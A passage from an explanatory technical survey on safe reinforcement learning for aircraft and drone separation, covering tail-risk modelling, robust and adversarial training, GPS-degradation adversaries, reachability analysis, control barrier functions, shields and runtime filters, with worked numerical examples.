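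This assumes that near misses and failures stay in the same proportion. If the errors follow the fatter-tailed double exponential distribution, an agent that meets the 8 NM cap will lose separation about once in 52,000 encounters. If pilots ignore one order in 1,000 and nobody notices, the agent can still meet the cap by adding about 0.4 NM of margin. It will then lose separation about once in 1,000 encounters, which is a million times the allowed rate.

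Another reply is to model the tail. Extreme value theory describes how far a quantity exceeds a high threshold u. For many distributions, the chance of exceeding it by a further distance y is close to

P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the fatness of the tail. The program fits both to the moderately bad outcomes it has seen, then calculates the CVaR of outcomes it has not. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built a training method on this idea, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended it to neural networks. In a test on financial hedging, the newer method behaved much like ordinary CVaR training in normal markets and had smaller losses in extreme ones.

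The calculation is very sensitive to ξ. If outcomes exceed the threshold with probability one in 1,000, the level they exceed with probability one in a billion is 13.8β above the threshold when ξ is 0 and 29.8β above it when ξ is 0.1. With 100 observations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. More simulation can reduce that error, but the method also assumes that the worst outcomes continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. Wind errors might follow that pattern, but an ignored order has a different cause, and if the data include no ignored orders, the fitted curve does not account for them.

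Designers can also set a less strict limit for training. Training with ordinary batches can enforce a limit of one in 1,000 on losses of separation, and other protections, such as a controller who notices a missed turn or the aircraft's own collision avoidance equipment, can reduce the risk by the remaining factor of a million. This works only if the protections rarely fail together, but some faults, such as a wrong altitude reading, can cause the agent, the controller and the equipment to make errors at the same time.

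## Training against worst-case outcomes

A limit on the probability of failure is only as reliable as the probabilities in the simulator. Worst-case training needs less information because the designer only has to specify which outcomes or probabilities are possible. Training then searches for the policy that does best under the worst of them.

### The robust MDP

An ordinary MDP has one set of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). A robust MDP has an uncertainty set, which contains every version of those probabilities that the designer considers possible. Under the definition in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a policy's score is its expected return under the worst version in the set. The value of a state is the best return that the agent can guarantee from there:

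V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) under P ) ]

In this robust Bellman equation, U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. The inner step finds the lowest value that each action could lead to, and the outer step picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Researchers often describe the inner step as an imaginary adversary picking the worst transition.

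Even in the worst version, disaster may not be certain. For example, if recordings suggest that pilots ignore between 0.1% and 2% of orders, the agent plans for 2%. A designer can also fill the set with single outcomes, such as every miss-distance error of up to 3 NM. The table uses this kind of set for A and B, with a penalty of 1 point per nautical mile of margin and 100 points for a loss of separation.

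| Order to B | Margin | Worst score, errors up to 1 NM | Worst score, errors up to 3 NM | Worst score, errors up to 6 NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 10° | 1.9 NM | −1.9 | −101.9 | −101.9 |
| Left 12.2° | 3.0 NM | −3.0 | −3.0 | −103.0 |
| Left 18.4° | 6.0 NM | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

If errors can reach 3 NM, the best margin is 3 NM, because a smaller one fails in the worst case and a larger one only lengthens the detour. Doubling the error bound to 6 NM doubles the margin. The penalty K hardly affects the margin. With a 3 NM bound, every K above 3 gives the same margin, whereas under average reward, raising K from 100 to a million increased the margin from 2.7 to 5.1 NM.

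The result therefore depends on the choice of bound, because the guarantee does not cover encounters where the error exceeds the bound. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 NM, about one encounter in 740 exceeds a 3 NM bound in the dangerous direction. If the standard deviation is 1.6 NM, one in 33 does.

### Why a steady wind looks worse than it is

The Bellman equation deals with one state at a time, so it is valid only if the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity. In its (s, a) form, the adversary chooses separately for each pair of state and action. In the more general s form, the adversary chooses separately for each state, before learning which action the agent has drawn.

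Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without such an assumption, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. With a rectangular set, each pass through the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error in the estimated values to at most γ times its previous size. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular sets lack this property.

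The rectangularity assumption fits a steady wind badly because it lets the adversary choose a new wind in every state. Suppose aircraft B is waiting to land and flies a fixed route of 40 NM north and 40 NM back south, and the forecast wind is wrong by up to 9.2 knots. A steady error from the south speeds B up on the way north and slows it down on the way back, so B finishes less than half a second late. A rectangular adversary can reverse the error when B turns round, so B has an unexpected headwind both ways and finishes 17 seconds late, almost 2 NM behind its plan.

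Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning about the wind. An unexpected tailwind of 9.2 knots moves B 0.15 NM ahead of its plan in the first minute. If the agent notices and slows B by 9.2 knots, the error stays at 0.15 NM instead of growing to 0.92 NM after six minutes. But a rectangular adversary could reverse the wind right after the correction, leaving B 18.4 knots too slow. An agent trained against this adversary has little reason to correct early and will keep a larger margin instead.

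One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much memory can help. The agent chooses between two actions every second step. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, the best worst-case policy is to choose at random, which gives an expected return of 24.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that remembers its first result gets 49.3. Memory would not help if the adversary could swap the actions before every choice.

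This exaggeration doesn't occur in every encounter. When B turns left to pass behind A, a tailwind is harmful for the whole six minutes, so the worst steady wind and the worst changing wind are the same if the agent gives one order and never corrects it.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) also warns that (s, a)-rectangular sets can make policies too conservative, and describes an alternative in which the transitions depend on a few shared factors. For wind, a simpler remedy is to have the adversary choose the wind once per flight and give the policy some past positions to learn from. This is more realistic, but the state-by-state calculation and its guarantee no longer apply.

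### Ignored orders and imprecise turns

Specifying an uncertainty set for thousands of states is difficult. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reduce the task to choosing one number, α, by letting the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. They define two models:

- **Replacement:** With probability α, the adversary's action b replaces the agent's action a.
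- **Blending:** The aircraft always carries out a mixture of the two, (1 − α)a + αb.

Replacement resembles an instruction that the pilot does not follow, and blending resembles one that the pilot follows imprecisely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, study the replacement model and give a medical parallel, a patient who forgets or refuses a prescribed drug. Their Bellman equation is

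V(s) = (1 − α) × max over a of Q(s, a) + α × min over b of Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the worst-case expected return after action a takes effect in state s. The agent's choice affects only the first term. If the agent randomised between two actions, that term would contain an average of their two values, which cannot exceed the larger one. The replacement model therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy, one that picks a single fixed action in each state.

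The blending model may not have a deterministic optimal policy, because the agent's and adversary's actions combine before they take effect. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. Suppose the adversary's weight in the blend, α, is 0.1. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, so the action carried out is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary cannot oppose both, so its best choice is 0. The action carried out is then 0.9 or −0.9, and the reward is 0.81 either way.

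Randomising helps here only because the adversary knows the policy and acts against it. Wind does not depend on which way B will turn, so the result is a poor reason to make a controller's instructions unpredictable.

Suppose that turns of up to 30 degrees either way are possible, α is 0.1, and the agent orders B to turn left by ten degrees. Under blending, the worst result is a left turn of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 degrees, and the aircraft pass 4.9 NM apart. Ordering slightly more than ten degrees restores the minimum separation. Under replacement, the adversary takes over in one case in ten and turns B right by four degrees, which puts the aircraft on a collision course. Ordering a larger left turn does not prevent this, so the agent has to detect the wrong turn and give another order.

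This is harsher than an ignored instruction, after which B flies straight on and passes A at 2 NM. For air traffic, designers could limit the adversary to the mistakes pilots make, such as not turning or turning the wrong way by the ordered amount. But the model is too lenient in drawing each replacement independently. With α at 1%, a pilot would ignore both an order and its repetition only once in 10,000 cases, but if the radio has failed, the repetition will not get through either.

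Tessler and colleagues tested both models on simulated robots, whose body masses they changed after training. On a one-legged hopping robot, replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending showed no clear pattern. In most tasks, both models did better than ordinary training, even without disturbances. But on a pole-balancing task, the agent trained with replacement did worse than the one trained ordinarily, perhaps because the adversary was too strong.

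### Training two policies against each other

In these experiments, the adversary was a second neural network. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had popularised this approach for neural network policies. They treat errors in the simulator as extra forces, so that unexpected friction, for example, becomes a push against the direction of motion. Training alternates between two stages:

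1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent trains against it.
2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary trains, earning as a reward whatever the agent loses.

For A and B, the adversary could control the wind error and the pilot's delay, within bounds. If the agent orders a left turn with little margin, the adversary learns to add a tailwind and delay the pilot's response, and the agent learns to turn further. The adversary has to keep learning, because an agent that always met a tailwind could learn to rely on it.

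A trained adversary concentrates on disturbances that hurt the agent's performance, whereas domain randomisation draws them regardless of what the agent does. In CVaR terms, a stronger adversary makes the agent train on a smaller and worse fraction of outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can make the task impossible.

They trained 50 policies per task with different random starts. In tests without any disturbance on a two-legged walker, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 5,854, and the best trained without one scored 5,418. On three of the five tasks, the best scores were nearly equal. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with masses and friction not seen in training. This is relevant to aircraft because the adversary applied only forces, yet training against it also helped with other errors in the simulator.

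Alternating training can fail to settle. Yu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which each player picks a number between −1 and 1. One player tries to raise the product of the two numbers and the other tries to lower it. When both improve their own choices in small steps, they keep moving around the solution, where both numbers are zero, instead of reaching it.

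Training against several adversaries can also help. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), agents trained against one adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but agents trained against a group of adversaries did better against a newly learned adversary.

### Drones with false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case training to drone separation. Its adversary changes only what the agent observes. The drones still move according to the simulator's normal equations, so the study does not test late or ignored orders.

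At each step, with probability R, a false observation replaces the true one. Each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 60 metres, speed by 2 metres per second and heading by five degrees. Because these limits apply to every drone, the apparent position of one drone relative to another can be off by up to 170 metres, which is more than the study's NMAC threshold of 100 metres.

A formula replaces the second network:

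false observation = true observation − κ × sign(gradient of V)

The gradient measures how the critic's predicted return V changes as each observed number increases. The formula uses it to shift each number by the full allowance κ in the direction that lowers V, which takes one gradient calculation instead of a search. If the critic is smooth, the error in the estimated worst value shrinks at least as fast as κ², so halving κ cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. The critic comes from an earlier policy trained on true observations and stays fixed, so the adversary does not change while the agent learns.

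Two extra terms in the training objective keep the policy stable. The first encourages similar actions for true and false observations, and the second keeps the policy close to the earlier policy when observations are true. Without the second term, near mid-air collisions were frequent even when all observations were true.

The researchers tested the policy in BlueSky on two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second, and each can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Results are averages over 100 episodes.

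| | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero NMACs up to | R ≈ 0.25 | R ≈ 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

With true observations, the two policies were about equally safe. Zongo and colleagues note that they did not compare their method with other robust training methods, so training with random observation noise might have worked as well. They also draw false observations independently at each step, whereas a real attacker may gradually move the reported position away from the true one. They expect their method's advantage to shrink against such persistent attacks.

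Another weakness is that the formula minimises the value of the false picture, so it tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is. An attacker who wanted a collision might make a dangerous situation look safe, as happened when B's minute-old position hid the conflict. Training on false alarms may not prepare an agent for such an attack.

Zongo and colleagues prove that the expected loss of return is at most

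γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

where Q_max is the largest possible size of an expected return. B is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities differ between true and false observations. With their γ of 0.99 and R = 0.35, this limit is informative only if B is below about 0.0017, because two returns can never differ by more than 2Q_max. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the proof, unless the policy's actions hardly change at all.

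### When some cases cannot be made safe

Worst-case training fails if the set includes a scenario that no policy can solve. Suppose A and B start one scenario 5.1 NM apart, flying straight at each other. They will lose separation in about half a second, whatever the agent orders. Every policy then has the same worst case, so improving in any other scenario doesn't change the objective. The same happens if the adversary is allowed to make the pilot ignore every order.

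So and colleagues look for the largest set of scenarios that one policy can keep safe, and train the policy at the same time. The difficulty is that a failure may be the scenario's fault or the policy's. In a simulator without randomness, however, a single safe run proves that the scenario is solvable. Their program trains a classifier on these proven cases together with less reliable evidence from failures. It then mixes three kinds of scenario in training:

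- ordinary ones from the designer's distribution
- ones that the classifier considers unsolvable, in case the policy can now solve them
- ones known to be solvable in which the current policy does badly

The tests included simulated robots, a driving task and a fixed-wing aircraft simulator. On hard cases, the method covered over 50% more than the best existing method. In the driving task, it trained far more on a rare situation in which the car must overtake through a narrow gap, and learned to do this safely where a competing method crashed. The results leave out solvable cases that none of the tested methods solved, because So and colleagues counted a case as solvable only if at least one of those methods had solved it.

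The method needs deterministic outcomes, which is a serious limitation for air traffic. If pilots' response times vary randomly, one run may be safe only because the pilot responded quickly. A designer could fix the wind and the pilot's delay within each scenario and then apply the method, but truly random outcomes would also need a probability limit.

### The case for planning for the worst

The argument for worst-case training has five premises:

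1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the rarest dangerous disturbances well enough to train on them.
2. Designers can still set useful bounds on those disturbances.
3. A policy that keeps aircraft apart under the worst disturbance within the bounds also does so under every other, whatever their probabilities.
4. Training can find such a policy.
5. The extra distance is worth its cost.

The first premise is well supported, because a few thousand recorded flights provide little evidence about the largest, rarest errors. The third premise is true by definition.

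Wind and navigation errors are easier to bound usefully than pilots' behavior, because any bound that allows for a pilot ignoring an order exceeds the safety margin. Where a bound is possible, data can help to set it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which chooses a bound from the errors in recorded cases. Given 999 recorded errors, for example, a designer can take the tenth largest as the bound. The next error will exceed it with a probability of at most 1%, provided that future flights resemble the recorded ones. Lowering that probability to one in a billion would require about a billion records.

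The fourth premise is only partly true for neural networks. A trained adversary may miss the worst disturbance, so a policy that withstands its attacks could still fail under another disturbance within the bounds.

Critics of the fifth premise can object that natural disturbances such as wind are not timed to do the most harm, and that an agent that assumes they are will give up efficiency for protection it rarely needs. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 NM and the bound is 6 NM, B would fly the 18-degree turn every time to guard against a one-in-a-billion error.

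One reply is that an adversary saves training time, because it can produce in every batch a failure that ordinary simulation rarely produces. Some real disturbances are also worst where they matter most, as Londner and Moss found for pilots' responses to collision avoidance advisories. And when a disturbance comes from an attacker, it really is hostile. These are good reasons to use an adversary to find difficult scenarios, but weaker reasons to judge a policy only by its worst result, except when defending against attacks.

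Too much caution can also create new conflicts. Suppose aircraft C flies alongside B, 15 NM to the west, at the same speed and altitude. With a 3 NM bound, B's turn takes it 7.6 NM off its route by the time it is closest to A, still more than 7 NM from C. With a 6 NM bound, B goes 10.8 NM off its route and comes within 5 NM of C. In dense traffic, the agent may find no manoeuvre that protects every pair against the full error, and then all policies tie again.

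Designers can reduce this problem by including C in the training scenarios, so that the new conflict counts against the turn. They can also tighten the bound. Seo and Bajcsy describe a simulated car whose steering may randomly reverse. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe either way, but it looks dangerous if the set includes impossible movements. In tests with a real robot arm, their calibrated method reduced a safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%.

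For air traffic, it seems best to set worst-case bounds on wind errors and ordinary delays, and to have simulated pilots ignore orders with some probability. The wind should stay steady within each flight. The agent can then keep a margin against wind errors and delays, and learn to check that pilots have followed its orders. The bounds, like designed margins, should vary with the look-ahead time.

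## Safe states and runtime filters

An agent that directs pilots has to notice a missed turn while there is still room for another turn. Training can teach this but does not remove every mistake, so designers can add a runtime filter, which checks or changes a policy's inputs or actions during operation. A filter that overrides orders has to identify which situations an aircraft can still escape.

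### Separated but no longer safe

Suppose A and B are at the same altitude, 6 NM apart, and flying straight at each other at 400 knots each. They are separated and break no rule, but they will be within 5 NM of each other in 4.5 seconds. In that time, a turn at a 25-degree bank changes an aircraft's heading by only six degrees, so no order can prevent the loss of separation.

The safe set consists of the states from which some available sequence of actions avoids failure under every disturbance considered. Whether a state belongs to it depends on how the designer expects the other aircraft to behave. In the table, the two aircraft again fly straight at each other, and A begins a 25-degree-bank turn as late as it can while still keeping them 5 NM apart.

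| What B does | Distance at which A must start turning |
|---|---|
| Turns away from A just as sharply | 11.2 NM |
| Flies straight on | 14.8 NM |
| Steers towards A as hard as it can | 17.8 NM |

At 13 NM, the aircraft are in the safe set if both pilots will turn, and outside it if B's pilot might not.

### Working backwards from a loss of separation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by starting from failure and calculating backwards in time. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain it with two en route aircraft and the 5 NM minimum. In a version with separate time steps, let V₀(s) be the present distance between the aircraft minus 5 NM. The calculation then repeats

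V_{k+1}(s) = min { V₀(s), max over a of [ min over w of V_k(s′) ] }

where a is the agent's order, w is the disturbance and s′ is the state that follows from both. After k rounds, V_k(s) is the smallest clearance above 5 NM that the agent can guarantee over the next k steps. The states where it is negative are those from which the disturbance can force a loss of separation. All others are safe for that period, and the order that achieves the maximum keeps them safe. As the steps become very short, the formula turns into a partial differential equation.

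The disturbance comes after the agent's action in the formula, so it can depend on that action. A guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for each action, even though, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a real disturbance does not react to the agent.

*Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos, 2009) treats wind as the disturbance in an encounter between two aircraft. A state counts as good only if the aircraft can stay apart and still meet their position and time constraints. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (2023) finds the starting positions from which a fixed avoidance procedure, which begins with an instant 90-degree turn, comes too late. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies reachability analysis to two satellites in the same orbit,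 which have little fuel for evasive manoeuvres.

The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. For two aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, three numbers describe the state, two for the relative position and one for the relative heading. A grid with 100 values of each has a million points. A third aircraft adds three numbers and increases the grid to a trillion points. Bansal and colleagues review ways of splitting large problems into smaller ones, but these methods depend on the structure of the problem.

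### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a cheaper way to keep a system in a safe set. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

with γ above 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, because each new value is at least a fraction of one that was not negative. A smaller γ is stricter. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, h then has to fall more slowly, which keeps the system further from the boundary.

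Let h be the distance between A and B minus 5 NM. If they are flying straight at each other from 15 NM apart, h is 10. In a 12-second step they close by 2.7 NM, so h falls to 7.3. The filter accepts this step with γ = 0.3, which requires h to stay above 7, but rejects it with γ = 0.2, which requires h to stay above 8.

It also rejects every alternative. The aircraft can still avoid each other from 15 NM, but h falls to 7.4 even if both turn as sharply as a 25-degree bank allows. With γ = 0.3, the filter runs out of permitted orders one step later. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function here, because the definition requires a permitted action in every safe state. A valid h has to include speed and direction. The guaranteed clearance from a reachability calculation over unlimited time qualifies, since it never decreases under the best orders, but the designer then has to do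 that computationally demanding calculation after all.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid that calculation by using a level 180-degree turn as a backup manoeuvre. Their filter counts a state as safe if the aircraft could complete the turn from there without crossing any limit, which it can check with a single simulated flight. As the aircraft nears the edge of the set of safe states, the filter blends the pilot's command with the backup. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designer chooses, so the share approaches 100% as h approaches zero.

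They tested the filter in September 2024 on a modified F-16 fighter. The pilot tried to break through a floor and a ceiling 4,000 feet apart and to fly across the edge of the permitted area. The filter kept the aircraft within these limits in all 14 test scenarios. However, the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter's model simplified how the aircraft's controls respond. The model also left out wind, and the filter did not have to avoid other aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work.

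### The value of a second order

The safe set takes account of what the agent can still do later, whereas the margins calculated so far mostly assume that nobody touches the flight after the first order. With a standard deviation of 1 NM, the one-in-a-thousand margin was 3.1 NM. Suppose instead that the agent can give a second order two minutes before the closest approach, when the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.5 NM. The margin has to cover only that remaining error:

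3.09 × 0.5 = 1.5 NM

B's first turn shrinks from 12.4 to 9.3 degrees. In about half of encounters, the aircraft will be closer than planned when the second order is given, and the agent will have to restore the margin.

This works only if the agent can still make the correction. The error that builds up before the second order has a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.5²), or 0.87 NM, so in one encounter in a thousand the agent has to recover more than 2.7 NM. Two minutes ahead, another 15 degrees of turn can recover 2.7 NM. Thirty seconds ahead, B's sharpest turn moves it only 1.1 NM off its track, so no order can restore the margin.

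The smaller margin makes the plan depend on the radio. If the radio fails before the second order, a margin of 1.5 NM leaves a 6% chance of losing separation. That may be acceptable if radio failures are rare enough, but an agent trained with a radio that never fails will rely too much on later corrections.

### Shields with a violation budget

Reachability and barrier functions treat a disturbance as either possible or impossible. A shield is a filter that permits only actions meeting a formal safety condition, and it can also work with probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for robust MDPs, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set.

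Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still run from now on. An order's cost is its worst-case average risk:

cost = max over P of [ average of the risk budget in the next state, under P ]

The order is allowed if its cost is within the current budget. The budget in each next state must be at least the failure risk that remains there under the best policy.

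Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and an order has a 10% chance of bringing A and B into a state where the risk is 5%. All other outcomes are free of risk. The order's risk is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, so the shield allows it. If recordings show only that the chance of reaching that state is between 2% and 25%, the order's risk may be as high as 1.25%, so the shield blocks it.

The budget then depends on the outcome. If the agent lands in the risky state, which has a known 10% chance, its budget becomes 5%, just enough for the best policy from there. Otherwise it can keep up to about 0.56%, because 90% of 0.56% and 10% of 5% add up to the original 1%. The agent may also randomise, choosing the blocked order with 80% probability and a risk-free order otherwise, for an average risk of exactly 1%. This gives the agent more freedom, but a controller might find it hard to accept a risky order that was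 permissible only because the agent might have picked another.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the original limit, as long as the true probabilities are in the set. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a shielded agent loses little or no return compared with the best safe policy. In practice, they estimate the set from samples, using intervals that contain all the true probabilities at once with 95% confidence.

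What the agent may do depends on the number of samples. If 3 out of 30 recorded cases led to the risky state, a 95% interval for that single probability reaches up to 27%, and the shield blocks the order. With 10 out of 100, the upper end is 18%, the cost is at most 0.9%, and the shield allows the order. Intervals that must all hold at once are wider than these.

Samples alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. If 1,000 pilots have all obeyed an order, the confidence interval for the share who would ignore it still extends to about 0.4%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that no transition is rarer than a stated minimum. The second assumption suits aviation poorly because the rarest events matter most there.

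They tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often led to high rewards, but with small and medium samples it frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met the requirement in all the tasks. With few samples they were overcautious, and in one Pacman variant the program could not build a shield because the sets of probabilities were too large for any policy to meet the limit. As samples increased, the rewards approached those achieved with a shield built from the true probabilities.

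Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes per run, too few to tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one, so the proof is stronger evidence for the shield than the measurements are. The method also needs a finite list of safety-relevant states. For aircraft, a designer would have to divide positions, speeds and headings into cells and collect samples for each combination of cell and order.

### Changing the action or the observation

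A filter can also act earlier, on what the policy observes. Zongo and Wei compared the two approaches on one drone separation policy, which they had trained on accurate positions and speeds. Their simulation followed the robust training study by Zongo and colleagues, with about 65 drones per episode, each choosing among the same three speed orders once a second.

They degraded the satellite navigation according to

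reported state = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state

where R runs from 0 to 1. The false state could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. An imaginary adversary chose it to hide danger, so drones appeared to be farther apart than they were. This is the kind of attack that the adversary in the robust training study tended not to produce.

Both filters first find the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports. The designer assumes a maximum degradation, R_max. With R_max = 0.7, a report can be off by 42 metres in each coordinate, so the filter treats the two drones of a pair as up to 84 metres closer together along each axis than reported.

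The action filter checks the policy's order against a barrier function in this pessimistic picture. The function is

h = |r|² − 100² + α (r · v)

where r and v are the relative position in metres and the relative velocity, and α sets the weight of the closing speed. With γ = 0.2, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, or the least bad one if it permits none. The observation filter simply passes the pessimistic picture to the policy and carries out whatever the policy chooses.

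When the filter overrode actions, the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs, here passes within 100 metres) was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unfiltered policy. Correcting the observations greatly reduced NMACs. The table gives NMACs per episode for R_max = 0.7, each averaged over 100 episodes.

| Degradation R | Unfiltered | Observations corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
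| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average smallest distance between drones also grew, from 250 to 375 metres.

With accurate navigation, the correction raised the NMAC rate from 0.02 to 0.08, or from two to eight NMACs in 100 episodes, probably because the drones slowed down for conflicts that did not exist. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a rise at least that large about one time in 18, so the rise is less certain than the improvements. But it fits the results for R_max = 1, where the rate with accurate navigation also exceeded that of the unfiltered policy. With R_max = 0.1, the correction was too small, and from R = 0.25 upwards the policy did almost as badly as without it. Zongo and Wei suggest matching R_max to the place, with about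 0.7 to 1 between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

According to Zongo and Wei, the action filter failed because its barrier function covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. An override interrupts such a sequence, whereas a corrected observation leaves the policy free to choose a new one. One change of speed, about 2.6 metres per second, moves a drone only 2.6 metres in the next second but 51 metres over 20 seconds, so a one-second check can hardly distinguish a good action from a bad one. A lack of options was not the main problem, since a permitted action almost always existed. Giving more weight to the closing speed made the action filter worse, and with α = 20 seconds it did more harm than good. The observation filter worked about equally well at every setting.

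The result supports filtering observations instead of actions only in a narrow setting. Zongo and Wei designed the barrier function by hand, applied it to a policy trained without it, and allowed only three actions. They also assumed accurate headings, and warn that an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing. They did not measure how much time the drones lost to extra caution.

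*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* removes two of these limitations for a simulated four-legged robot. A group of neural networks predicts whether the robot will fall within a fixed number of steps, and the filter gives extra weight to the most pessimistic predictions. The filter then changes the robot's movement as little as possible to satisfy a barrier-like condition. The policy trains with the filter in place and loses reward for actions that the filter changes, so it learns to need fewer corrections.

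Under sudden pushes and random errors in its actions, the robot completed more runs than one with a one-step barrier filter, and far more than one with no filter. A look-ahead of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. Networks that predicted 50 steps ahead were harder to train and made the robot too cautious. Action filters can therefore work well if they look far enough ahead and the policy learns alongside them. Aircraft would need to look minutes ahead, and much more can change in that time.

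*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) describes an add-on that also changes the policy's inputs, but does not look for a worst case. It makes five copies of the observed traffic and randomly shifts every number in each copy by up to a tenth of its range. It then runs each copy through the policy network five times with a random fifth of some units switched off. From these results it draws one action per copy and takes a majority vote, so an action that the policy would choose only for one exact set of readings tends to lose the vote.

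A speed-control policy trained in one simple sector was tested in three others without retraining. The table shows the average number of aircraft that left each sector without a loss of separation.

| Sector | Policy alone | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.05 |

The gain was largest in heavy traffic in sector C, where the average rose from 18.80 to 29.20. In the ordinary traffic shown in the table, the shifted copies alone beat the combination in all three sectors, and the switched-off units alone beat it in sectors C and D. The method is easy to add to an existing policy, but it offers no guarantee, because all 25 runs of the network can share the same mistake.

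### What a safety guarantee takes for granted

Zongo and Wei stress that action filtering has the advantage that it can come with a proof that does not depend on the policy. Such a proof may matter more to a regulator than a better average in simulation. In their tests, however, NMACs still occurred even though the filter nearly always found a permitted action. Unless the rare cases where it found none account for all the NMACs, at least one other condition of the proof must have failed. A claim that a filter keeps aircraft apart depends on five such conditions.

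The disturbances have to stay within their bound. A wide bound is safer but may leave the policy little freedom. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* when they flew a small drone through a narrowing artificial canyon. Their filter calculates every position the drone could reach and replaces any action that could take it into a wall or a state from which it could not return. The filter accepted 25% of the policy's actions in the canyon with a fixed worst-case bound on the air disturbances, and 63% with a bound that it kept re-estimating from recent flight as the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

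These percentages measure how freely the policy can act, not how safe the drone is. If the disturbances were normally distributed, one in 370 would fall outside the three-standard-deviation range. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also say their method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone, because that can't be predicted from recent data. An ignored order is a similar case.

The safe set must also be correct, which requires an accurate model and accurate observations. The F-16's g-force crossed its limits because the model of its controls was too simple. Setting the limit slightly lower easily compensates for a small error of this kind. A false heading that makes a head-on encounter look like a crossing is much worse, because the filter then checks the order against the wrong type of encounter.

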